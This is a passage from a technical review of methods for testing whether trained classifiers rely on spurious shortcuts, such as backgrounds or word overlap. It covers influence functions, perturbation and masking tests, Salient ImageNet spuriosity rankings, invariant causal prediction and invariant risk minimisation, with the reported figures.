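| Influence function, normalised | 0.56 | −0.35 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| Distance in the model's own embedding | 0.57 | −0.27 |

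The pairs that the standard influence function ranked as most influential had barely more overlap than random pairs. A tester who treated high overlap among influential pairs as a necessary sign of reliance would have cleared a model that was probably making these errors because of overlap. The higher overlap became visible when the gradients were normalised so that only their direction counted. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observed that without this step, the same high-loss training examples tend to dominate the ranking for every test input.

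A score can also do well on removal and still fail to reveal the shortcut. The two scores with the largest effects in the last column found the least overlap. This ordering is not stable, though. When only 50 pairs were removed, the similarity scores had the largest effects.

They also ranked the training pairs by similarity in a general-purpose sentence encoder that had not been fine-tuned on the task. The overlap was 0.39 to 0.41, the same as for random pairs. This partly answers the objection about resemblance, because pairs that generally resemble the test input do not have unusually high overlap. The 0.56 therefore reflects how the fine-tuned model in particular groups its inputs.

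Even more accurate influence estimates can miss a shortcut, because removing any one of the examples that teach it may change little. Kumar (2026) reports in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that a fully trained model classifies examples that fit a spurious correlation by a shared rule and fits the exceptions individually. Applying a fixed perturbation to the inputs flips the model's predictions far more often on the exceptions than on the other examples. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and gave them more weight in retraining. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true combinations were known, so the method had evidently found many of the exceptions.

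The top of the ranking may be full of exceptions to the rule, because the model can learn the rule without any one of the pictures that support it, and each one has a small gradient once the model is confident about it. The first premise is safer as a claim about a group: if the model relies on grass, removing or reweighting the grass pictures together should change the prediction.

### A matched comparison

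One way to account for base rates is to compare training examples that have the same label but differ in the suspect feature. In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) average the influence of examples that share the test input's label and its spurious feature, then subtract the average for examples that share only the label. If the model ignores the feature, the difference should be close to zero.

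They tested this on a planted shortcut. They trained BERT to classify texts as short or long, and each text opened with "Negative." or "Positive.", which matched the class 90% of the time. The gap averaged 0.093 over 40 inputs. It was 0.019 for a model trained on the same texts without the opening words, so a small gap can appear even when a model could not have learned the shortcut. The two groups in this test should differ only in the planted word, whereas photos of cows on sand may also differ from photos of cows on grass in breed, pose or lighting, any of which could produce a gap.

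They then alternated ordinary training steps with steps that adjusted the model to shrink the gap. The gap fell to 0.035, and accuracy on test texts where the opening word was uninformative rose from 76.0% to 80.5%, compared with 85.0% for the model trained without the words. The improvement in accuracy supports the diagnosis, but the extra steps removed 78% of the excess gap and only half of the accuracy loss. A small gap is weaker evidence that a model ignores the feature if the model was trained to shrink that gap.

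### Locating the part that matters

With all of these methods, someone still has to suspect a feature before checking for it. Adebayo and colleagues found that influence rankings fail when the tester does not already know what the shortcut is. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, obtained a similar result with nine graduate students. The researchers planted certain adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews so that these words predicted the sentiment, trained a model on the reviews, and asked the students to work out from the model's mistakes which words it had learned to use. When students saw only the influential training reviews, they were right 3.7% of the time and mostly gave up early. They were right 31.6% of the time with a saliency map of the test review, and 47.0% of the time with influential training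 reviews whose important words were highlighted. Reading whole examples clearly did not work, but the study is too small to show much about the difference between the last two figures.

The highlighting comes from treating the influence score as an output to be explained. The gradient of the score with respect to the training input shows which words or pixels would, if slightly changed, most alter that example's influence on the prediction:

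$$\text{importance} = \nabla_{x_j} I(x_j, y_j;\, \text{test})$$

Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat the features they find from influential examples as candidates, then check them by editing inputs. In a classifier of offensive tweets, the candidates included "you" and the exclamation mark. Masking "you" changed 13.6% of predictions and masking the exclamation mark changed 7.6%, while masking a random word changed 1.8%. In a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, the influential examples often shared the test question's form, "Is X the same as Y?". Changing the question to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% changed.

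Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extended the method to images. Standard influence functions often gave them outliers, so they scored each training image by the cosine between its gradient and the test image's. They then computed the gradient of that score with respect to the training image's pixels, and averaged this map over several noisy copies of the image to make it less erratic.

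In their main demonstration, they added a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep, then fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. The test pictures had no square, and the network often misclassified the sheep in them as cows. For one of these errors, they applied a common saliency method, Grad-CAM, which highlighted the sheep. Grad-CAM could not have highlighted the cause of the error, because the cause was the missing square. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the influence map for the top one was concentrated on the square.

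The map suggests that the model relies on the red square, because it highlights the square and not the sheep. Finding sheep with red squares among the influential examples is not evidence by itself, because the training sheep had them. Resemblance to the test picture is also an unlikely explanation, because that picture has no square.

They also varied the strength of the shortcut by training small networks to classify dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch on anywhere from 0% to 100% of the dogs. They then tested the networks on ships with the same patch. As more dogs carried the patch, the networks misclassified more patched ships, which is direct evidence of reliance. The share of the most important training pixels that fell inside the patch also rose. Part of that rise may simply reflect the greater number of patched dogs, because a bright square could attract large gradients whatever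 the network has learned. Training a network with the patch on equal shares of all three classes would help separate this effect from reliance.

A further experiment tested whether the highlighted pixels account for an image's influence. Bacha and George kept only a fraction of the pixels in an influential image, replaced the rest with an average value, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 with the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 with a random 20%. The complete image lowered it by 0.218, so the highlighted pixels produced only about a third of the full reduction. The comparison with random pixels may also make the method look better than it is, because randomly scattered pixels rarely preserve a recognisable shape.

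### Tracing influence to internal concepts

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) say in *Concept Influence* that influence scores for a single test input favour training examples that match its surface wording. Instead of measuring influence on the loss for that input, they measure it on the activity of a direction inside the model that represents a chosen concept. They tested this on language models fine-tuned on data that was half harmless and half harmful, such as bad medical advice. Removing the examples that scored highest for an "evil" direction and retraining made the models less malicious, and worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The same method could be used to find which pictures taught a model to represent grass. But a model can represent grass without using it to recognise cows, so the result would not establish reliance.

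*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) connects internal features to the output using MOSAIC, a method for models that take both images and text. MOSAIC splits each training example's influence among internal features, then traces each share to a phrase or a region of the image. In one model that answers questions about pictures, switching off the 256 features with the most influence changed 38.3% of its answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active features. Removing the test image could almost reverse the ranking of training examples (rank correlation as low as −0.80), while the rankings of internal features remained positively correlated. The list of influential examples can therefore change a great deal while the model uses many of the same features.

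### Comparing two training procedures

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, avoid much of the resemblance problem by comparing two ways of training on the same data. A test image resembles the same training images under both procedures, so a difference in influence has to come from how the procedures use them. The method has five steps:

1. For each procedure, train many models on random halves of the data and fit datamodels, which give every test image a vector of weights, one for each training example.
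2. Scale the vectors to equal length, then subtract from each vector under procedure A the part that lies along its counterpart under procedure B. What remains is influence specific to A.
3. Find the main directions of variation in these remainders, and collect the test images that align most closely with each.
4. Look at those images and guess what feature they share.
5. Add the feature to other images and measure how the models' confidence changes under each procedure.

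For example, they compared training with and without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). One direction picked out spiders on webs. When they overlaid a web on test images of all kinds, confidence in "spider" rose much more in the models trained with augmentation. The table gives the average change in confidence, in percentage points, for the six features they tested. It shows a range where different parts of the paper give different figures.

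| Feature added | Label | More affected procedure | Less affected procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | With augmentation: +11 to +15 | Without: +1 |
| Yellow dots | Salamander | With augmentation: +14 | Without: +2 |
| Yellow patch | Land bird | No pre-training: +9 to +12 | Pre-trained: −4 to −2 |
| Human face | Land bird | Pre-trained: +3 to +4 | No pre-training: −1 to 0 |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | Low-noise training: +11 to +14 | High-noise: +8 to +9 |
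| Rectangles | Truck | Low-noise training: +5.5 to +7 | High-noise: +1.5 to +2 |

All six guesses were right about which procedure would respond more. The edit was still needed, because the black-and-white patch considerably raised confidence in "dog" under both procedures. A tester who looked only at the influence specific to one procedure could have wrongly concluded that the other did not rely on the pattern.

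The method can find differences that predictions alone do not show. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only test images for which the two procedures usually produced the same prediction. Five of the six directions were almost unchanged, with cosine similarities to the originals of at least 0.977, but the similarity for the human-face direction was only 0.74.

The method takes a lot of compute. The experiments used 50,000 to 120,000 trained models for each training procedure, though on Waterbirds 5,000 gave similar datamodels. The results describe the average model a procedure produces, and individual models from the same procedure can differ. The last step, adding the suspect feature to a model's inputs and measuring the response, still works with a single trained model.

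## Adding, removing and replacing a feature to test reliance

A perturbation test needs no training data and no gradients, only the ability to run the trained model on an input before and after an edit. Let $f(x)_k$ be the probability that the model gives to label $k$ on input $x$ (for a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, it would be the score), and let $x'$ be the edited input. The effect of the edit is

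$$\Delta(x) = f(x')_k - f(x)_k$$

A tester can average this over $m$ inputs with or without its sign:

$$\text{mean effect} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta(x_j), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|\Delta(x_j)|$$

If an edit raises the probability of "cow" by 20 percentage points in half the pictures and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the mean effect is zero but the sensitivity is 20. But sensitivity can't be negative, so almost any edit gives a positive value, and the tester needs a comparison edit that leaves the feature alone. Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked random words for this reason when they tested whether a classifier relied on the word "you".

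### Three kinds of edit

Adding a feature to inputs that lack it tests whether the feature is enough to change the prediction. Shah and colleagues did this by overlaying a spider's web on unrelated pictures. Removing a feature from inputs that have it tests whether the model needs it to make the same prediction. Replacing a feature, such as swapping grass for sand, tests whether the prediction depends on the feature's value.

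A replacement is harder to interpret because it removes one value and adds another. If the probability of "cow" falls when sand replaces grass, the model may have used the grass as evidence for cows, the sand as evidence for camels, or both. Testing several new backgrounds helps to distinguish these explanations. Removing a feature from a picture has the same problem, because whatever fills the gap, even a grey rectangle, can also affect the prediction.

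Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two standard measures based on removing features. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the model's confidence after removing a set of features, and sufficiency as the drop after removing everything else. A small drop in the sufficiency test means that the chosen features can support the prediction on their own, which is a stricter requirement than changing the prediction when added to a complete input.

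Removing a feature and adding it can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a model recognises cows by two cues, grass and fences, which usually appear together. It starts from a score of −4, adds 8 for each cue present, and converts the total $s$ to a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

| Cues in the picture | Score | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 1.8% |
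| Grass only | 4 | 98.2% |
| Fence only | 4 | 98.2% |
| Both | 12 | over 99.9% |

Removing the grass from a picture with both grass and a fence lowers the probability by only 1.8 points, because the fence alone is enough to keep it high. Adding grass to a picture with neither raises the probability by 96.4 points. A tester who only removed grass would miss the model's heavy reliance on it.

Recording the score instead of the probability would solve the problem here, since both edits change the score by 8. But it would not help if the model added 8 only once, whether one cue or both were present. Removing the grass would then leave the score unchanged at 4, and only removing both cues would reveal the reliance.

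The reverse can happen if the model starts from −12, because it then needs both cues. Adding grass to a picture with neither raises the probability by only 1.8 points, while removing grass from a picture with both lowers it by 96.4. A null result in one direction therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the feature. The redundant cue can also be a core feature. When the cow is large and clear, its shape can keep the probability high without the grass, just as the fence can, so removing the grass from easy pictures will tend to understate reliance.

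### From candidate features to a paired test

For text, UNMASK automates the whole process, from proposing suspect features to testing whether a model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI. Besides "entailment" and "contradiction", MNLI has the label "neutral", for pairs in which the premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. The process has six steps:

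1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. This produced 625 candidates.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. After the removal of duplicates, 172 candidates remained.
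3. The program runs every candidate on every example and looks for associations with a label, using Fisher's exact test and a correction for the large number of tests. An association must appear in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The program then ranks the survivors by strength, coverage and precision, and keeps ten.
4. For each of the ten, the program looks at examples where the cue is present but the label is not the one that the cue predicts. If negation predicts contradiction, for instance, these are the pairs with negation that are not contradictions. The model should answer "contradiction" more often on them than on pairs without negation.
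5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code from step 1 confirms that the cue has gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited pair without knowing what the label should be, and a failed edit goes back to GPT-4o with feedback.
6. A paired t-test compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after each edit. The program counts a feature as used if removing it lowers this probability by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

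All ten features passed the fourth step on both models. The edits then confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results for each of three random seeds. RoBERTa erred more often on sentences with the other four features, but the edits did not confirm that these features caused the errors. This can happen because sentences that share a feature tend to share other properties too.

The table gives the average change in the probability of the associated label, in percentage points. Where the verdicts differ, the figure is BERT's.

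| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Overlap ratio above 40% | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in one sentence only | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
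| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposed absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

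The last row is poor evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee reliance, though that may be true in general. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it because the feature was rejected despite having the highest odds ratio. But its average change of −7.4 points is larger than two of the changes that passed, and close to the −7.9 for negation. The main difference is that negation had 421 edited pairs and this feature had 27. By the paper's own calculation, a test with so few pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The result is inconclusive, and a tester should not report it as an absence of reliance.

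Retraining gives some evidence that the models relied on the confirmed features. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to discount what these features could predict, its accuracy on HANS, the diagnostic set in which word overlap is misleading, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa's accuracy started at 74.5% and rose by only 4.1 points.

### The null result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the process on BERT models trained to classify film reviews from two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The statistical step selected ten features for each, and nearly all were lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB appeared in enough examples to test, but the edits confirmed none of them. The average change was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB.

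They had expected this, because sentiment words express what the task measures. They conclude that the models had learned to ignore these correlations, but the edits could not have shown that. Each edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so other words still conveyed it, and an average IMDB review has 231 words or word pieces. As in the example of the grass and the fence, the model may use "excellent" whenever it appears and still not need it.

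Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They erased the directions that correspond to the eight IMDB features from the model's internal representation, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They attribute the fall to the method being too coarse, because it erases sentiment in general, not just the listed words. Whether or not that explains the fall, it is safe to conclude from the edits that the models do not depend on those particular words when the rest of the review agrees with them.

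### Whether an edit changes only what it should

An edit meant to remove one cue can also change the correct label or remove other cues. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks and found that 98 had removed the cue and 94 had left the correct label unchanged. Five of the six edits that changed the label were among the 50 MNLI edits, typically where GPT-4o had softened a word, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

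A failure rate of 10% could matter for effects of this size. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, an accurate model should lower its probability for "contradiction", perhaps by nearly 100 points. One such edit in ten could then lower the average by up to 10 points, even if the model uses no shortcut. Comparing the models helps to rule this out for the three features confirmed only on BERT. BERT and RoBERTa received the same edited pairs, so changed labels should have affected both, but RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points on average for these features. For the six features on which both models responded, label changes may still account for part of the effects.

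Features that occur together are also hard to test separately, because GPT-4o tries to remove all the listed features at once. In one example, the premise mentions that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies it with "neither" and "no one". The edit changed these to "cannot" and "unknown" and deleted "all" from the premise, which removed four features. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper bound on each feature's contribution. The edited hypothesis is still negative, but the code counts the negation as removed because "cannot" is not on the list of negation words.

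A stricter version of the test used a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. Removing cues together confirmed that both models relied on all ten, with the probability of "toxic" dropping by 24 to 67 points. Removing one cue and keeping the others confirmed nine on BERT, but the effect of interjections was not significant (p = 0.068). Joint removal exaggerates the importance of a cue that merely accompanies others, while single removal can miss a cue that has a substitute, so using both gives a fuller picture of reliance.

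The largest drop in that dataset came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably valid evidence that a comment is toxic, so these words may not be spurious.

### Corrupting regions of a picture

A program can check whether a word has been removed from a sentence, but pictures aren't divided into units like words, so a tester first has to find the pixels that make up the feature. Singla and Feizi used the neurons of a separate network as feature detectors to build Salient ImageNet, a set of 52,521 ImageNet pictures with core and spurious regions marked. They chose a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

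For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi took the five neurons in the network's last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score. Crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps of the responsible regions, and judged whether the neuron responded to the object, the background or a separate object. Singla and Feizi then applied each judgment to the 65 training pictures of the class with the highest activation, using the neuron's heatmap to mark the region. To check this step, they showed other workers the top and bottom five of the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both groups.

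To test a model, they add random noise to the marked region and measure the drop in accuracy. With $m$ for the heatmap (values from 0 to 1), $z$ for the noise and $\sigma$ for its strength, the edited picture is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. They preferred noise to blacking the region out because ordinary models have not trained on pictures with black holes, and because weak noise leaves the content visible if the heatmap is slightly wrong.

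The clearest example is the class "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of its pictures correctly. Adding noise to any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any core region, such as the bird's head. Of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature, 34 had a spurious feature whose corruption lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than corrupting some core feature did. Larger regions receive more noise in total, but the pattern was similar when Singla and Feizi equalised the total noise.

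The large drop for water is good evidence that the model is sensitive to changes in that region. The small drop for the head is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the duck, because the wings and body remained intact. It is fairer to compare the drop from corrupting all the core regions together with the drop from corrupting all the spurious ones. Singla and Feizi did this for four networks and found similar drops at every strength of noise. They conclude that the networks do not distinguish much between the two kinds of region.

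In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the marking to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and these pairs covered 357 classes. The researchers also replaced the noise with three edits, each aimed at one kind of information. Turning a region grey removes its colour, blurring it removes fine texture, and cutting it into patches and rotating each one breaks up its shape. For spurious features, they excluded from the edit any part of the region that overlapped with a core feature.

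Wang and colleagues applied these edits to two networks of about the same size, a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-Small, which is a vision transformer that processes a picture as a grid of patches. Across features and edits, the two networks' drops in accuracy had a correlation of 0.724, so the networks were largely sensitive to the same things. Their results differed most for rotated patches, which often lowered the ResNet's accuracy but hardly affected the transformer's. The team attributes this to vision transformers' known tolerance for changes to patches. If so, rotating patches is a weaker test of the transformer's reliance on a feature, and a smaller drop does not mean that it relies on the feature less.

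Removing a spurious feature can improve a prediction, although a simple account of shortcuts would predict the opposite. In one picture of a computer, blurring the keyboard and desk had this effect. Workers had marked both as spurious for the computer's class, but ImageNet has separate classes for keyboards and desks, so these cues can pull the prediction away from the correct label. Such overlap is common, and 63.8% of the spurious features that Wang and colleagues found were part of the definition of another class. The sign of each effect therefore matters as well as its size, because a tester who looks only for drops in accuracy will miss these cases.

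### Inputs unlike anything in training

The usual objection to replacing a feature with grey patches, noise or mask symbols is that the model has never seen such inputs, so nobody can tell whether a drop in confidence comes from losing the feature or from the strangeness of the input.

Hase and colleagues disagree with this framing. They say that, for a given trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the output. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. They object instead that the size of the change depends on things the model did not learn from its data.

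They imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with BERT's mask symbol, so the input is always a lone mask. That input never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. Suppose the model gives "good" a 95% probability of being positive. If its output for the mask is 50%, the word appears to contribute 45 percentage points. If another seed makes the output for the mask 90%, the word appears to contribute only 5, even though both models may have learned the same thing about "good".

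Their remedy is to include such inputs in training. For every example in a batch, they add a copy with the same label but between 50% and 95% of its words removed. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. It makes later removal tests more meaningful, but only for models trained this way. Applying it to an existing model would change what that model relies on.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) describe a case where masking failed to reveal a shortcut that the model very probably had. They trained a vision transformer on a version of Waterbirds in which 98% of the birds had the matching background, land or water. On balanced test pictures, its accuracy differed by 41.6 points between the best and worst combinations of bird and background, compared with only 6 points for the same kind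 of network trained on balanced data.

They then used heatmaps to estimate which regions the model used for the task and which were linked to the background, and they masked an eighth of each picture.

| Region masked | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the background | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Random | −2.6 | +12.3 |
| Linked to the task | −18.5 | +40.3 |

If the first mask had removed the shortcut, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew slightly. The model may still have found the shortcut in the remaining seven eighths of the picture, which presumably contained plenty of forest or water. Masks may also disturb the model whatever they cover, as the random ones clearly did. In chest X-rays, where the shortcut was the patient's sex, masking reduced the transformer's gap by 7.3 points with one version of the heatmaps and increased it by 3.2 points with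 another. Achara and colleagues call these masking tests inconclusive.

Verified edits like UNMASK's avoid the problem by producing ordinary sentences. A complete run on MNLI costs under $10, but the language models that write and check the edits introduce errors. Such edits also work only for features that a line of code can detect, which excludes topic and style.

### Drawing plausible replacements

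*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) proposes to keep the edited inputs close to the training data by choosing the new value at random from values that are plausible given the rest of the input. If $x_S$ is the feature and $x_{-S}$ everything else, the tester draws replacements from a conditional distribution

$$\tilde{x}_S \sim Q(x_S \mid x_{-S})$$

and runs the model on each result. The feature counts as important if the output for the real input is extreme compared with the outputs for the replacements. The tester needs a good model of $Q$, which is hard to obtain for pictures. Taking replacement values from another environment is a simpler option.

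A more serious problem with conditional replacement is that the stronger a spurious correlation is, the less of the model's reliance on it the test detects. Suppose that 90% of cows stand on grass and 10% on sand, and that moving a cow from grass to sand lowers the probability of "cow" by 60 points. If the tester takes a picture of a cow on grass and draws new backgrounds in proportion to how often they occur with cows, nine out of ten draws will be grass again, and the average drop will be only 6 points. If 99% of cows stand on grass, the average drop will be 0.6 points. The output for the original picture won't look extreme either, because most of the replacements give the same output.

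A test for a shortcut has to depart somewhat from the training data, because it must include inputs that break the correlation, and those are rare in training by definition. A cow on a beach and a cow in front of a grey rectangle are both unusual, but only the first is an input the model might receive in use. Testers can weaken the objection to unusual inputs by preferring edits of that kind.

### Comparing pictures as they are

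The remaining way to avoid strange inputs is to use unedited pictures. Wang and colleagues compare real pictures that contain a spurious cue with real pictures of the same class that don't. They criticise the noise test because its pictures are unnatural, its results are sensitive to the strength of the noise, and some models were trained on noisy pictures, so their drops can't be compared with those of other models.

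Their alternative uses the same neurons as detectors. For class $c$ with spurious neurons $S(c)$, the "spuriosity" of a picture is its average activation on those neurons, after standardising each by its mean $\mu_{ic}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ic}$ within the class:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$. They rank the validation pictures of each class by this value and subtract a model's accuracy on the ten lowest from its accuracy on the ten highest. They call the difference the spurious gap. For otters, the highest-ranked pictures show water and the lowest show otters on land.

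Wang and colleagues found that all 89 models they tested were less accurate on the low-ranked pictures, by 10 to 30 points on average. The gaps varied much more between classes than between models, and the average correlation between two models' gaps across classes was 0.69. They infer that the cues a model relies on depend far more on its training data than on its training method.

If the pictures are left unedited, the two groups can differ in other ways, as they can with matched training examples. If otters on land are more often partly hidden, every model will show a gap, whether or not it uses water. Retraining partly addresses this concern. Wang and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures of each class. The gap fell below 5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3. Randomly chosen pictures did not have this effect. Because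 only the last layer changed, the models' internal features must already have contained enough information to recognise many of the low-ranked pictures.

The groups can also differ in a way that hides reliance or reverses the gap. In 15.7% of the classes, models did better when the cue was weak. For "car wheel", where the cue is the car's body, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked pictures. Many of these pictures show a car, and the models presumably label them as cars. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked pictures contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. The models may well associate car bodies with wheels, but the comparison cannot detect this, because a car body is stronger evidence for a different and often equally correct answer.

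## Whether sensitivity to a feature stays stable across environments

A causal relation tends to hold wherever people collect data, while a spurious correlation depends on local circumstances. If high blood pressure causes strokes, it does so at every hospital. The metal token on chest X-rays predicts pneumonia only while technicians keep placing it the same way. Cross-environment tests measure a quantity that should stay constant if a model uses only causal features, so a change in it suggests a shortcut.

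Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables. The cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The label $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and its effect $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Two environments differ only in $\sigma^2$. The table shows the weights least-squares regression gives each input.

| Inputs | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
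|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 on $X_1$, 0.909 on $X_2$ | 0.048 on $X_1$, 0.952 on $X_2$ |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. But using both inputs gives more accurate predictions within each environment, so ordinary training puts nearly all the weight on $X_2$. The model then fails in any environment where something such as a faulty sensor disturbs $X_2$.

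### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that some unknown set of variables $S^*$ determines the label in the same way in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F_\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^e \perp X^e_{S^*}$$

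The weights $\gamma^*$ are non-zero only for variables in $S^*$. The weights, the intercept $\mu$ and the noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the variables in $S^*$. The inputs may have any distribution in each environment. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of the label satisfy these conditions as long as the environments do not interfere with the label.

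The procedure, called invariant causal prediction (ICP), goes through every possible set of variables $S$. The faster of its two versions works like this:

1. Fit one linear regression of the label on the variables in $S$, using the pooled data.
2. Test whether the regression's errors have the same mean and variance in every environment, and reject $S$ if they do not.
3. Report the variables that appear in every set that survived.

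$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S$$

If the test wrongly rejects a valid set with probability at most $\alpha$, then $\hat S$ contains only variables from $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because the test accepts the true set $S^*$ with at least that probability, and when it does, $\hat S$, the intersection of all accepted sets, must be a subset of $S^*$.

This guarantee covers false inclusions but not omissions. With only one environment, the empty set also passes the test, so the intersection is empty and the procedure identifies no causes. A variable's absence from $\hat S$ is therefore not evidence that it is spurious. Adding environments can only extend the list of identifiable causes, and the tester does not need to know what differs between them. The tester can even create environments by splitting a single dataset, provided that the label does not affect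 the variable used for the split. A variable that precedes the label in time meets this condition.

The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, so 20 variables require about a million regressions. Photographs have far too many pixels for this, and a single pixel is not a plausible cause of a label. The procedure can also fail on simple problems. In the three-variable example, the errors of the correct regression have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test would reject the correct set.

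### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn causal features from raw inputs. They split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

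$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

Colored MNIST, whose digits have misleading colours, shows why the constraint should exclude spurious features. When a digit is red, its label is 1 about 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses only colour should match its confidence to those rates, so no single colour-only classifier is optimal in both environments. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape should be 75% confident in every environment.

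Solving this exactly is very hard, because checking the constraint means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole network as $\Phi$, fixes the classifier at multiplication by 1, and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The penalty is positive if scaling the network's outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the method reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. No invariant model could exceed 75% there.

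Later work found that this success does not carry over reliably. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. They then changed the error rates so that, in training, the digit was wrong 10% of the time and the colour 20% or 25%. In the test environment, the colour was wrong 90% of the time. The table shows squared losses; a model that always outputs zero would score 0.5.

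| Method | Training, colour wrong 20% | Training, colour wrong 25% | Test, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
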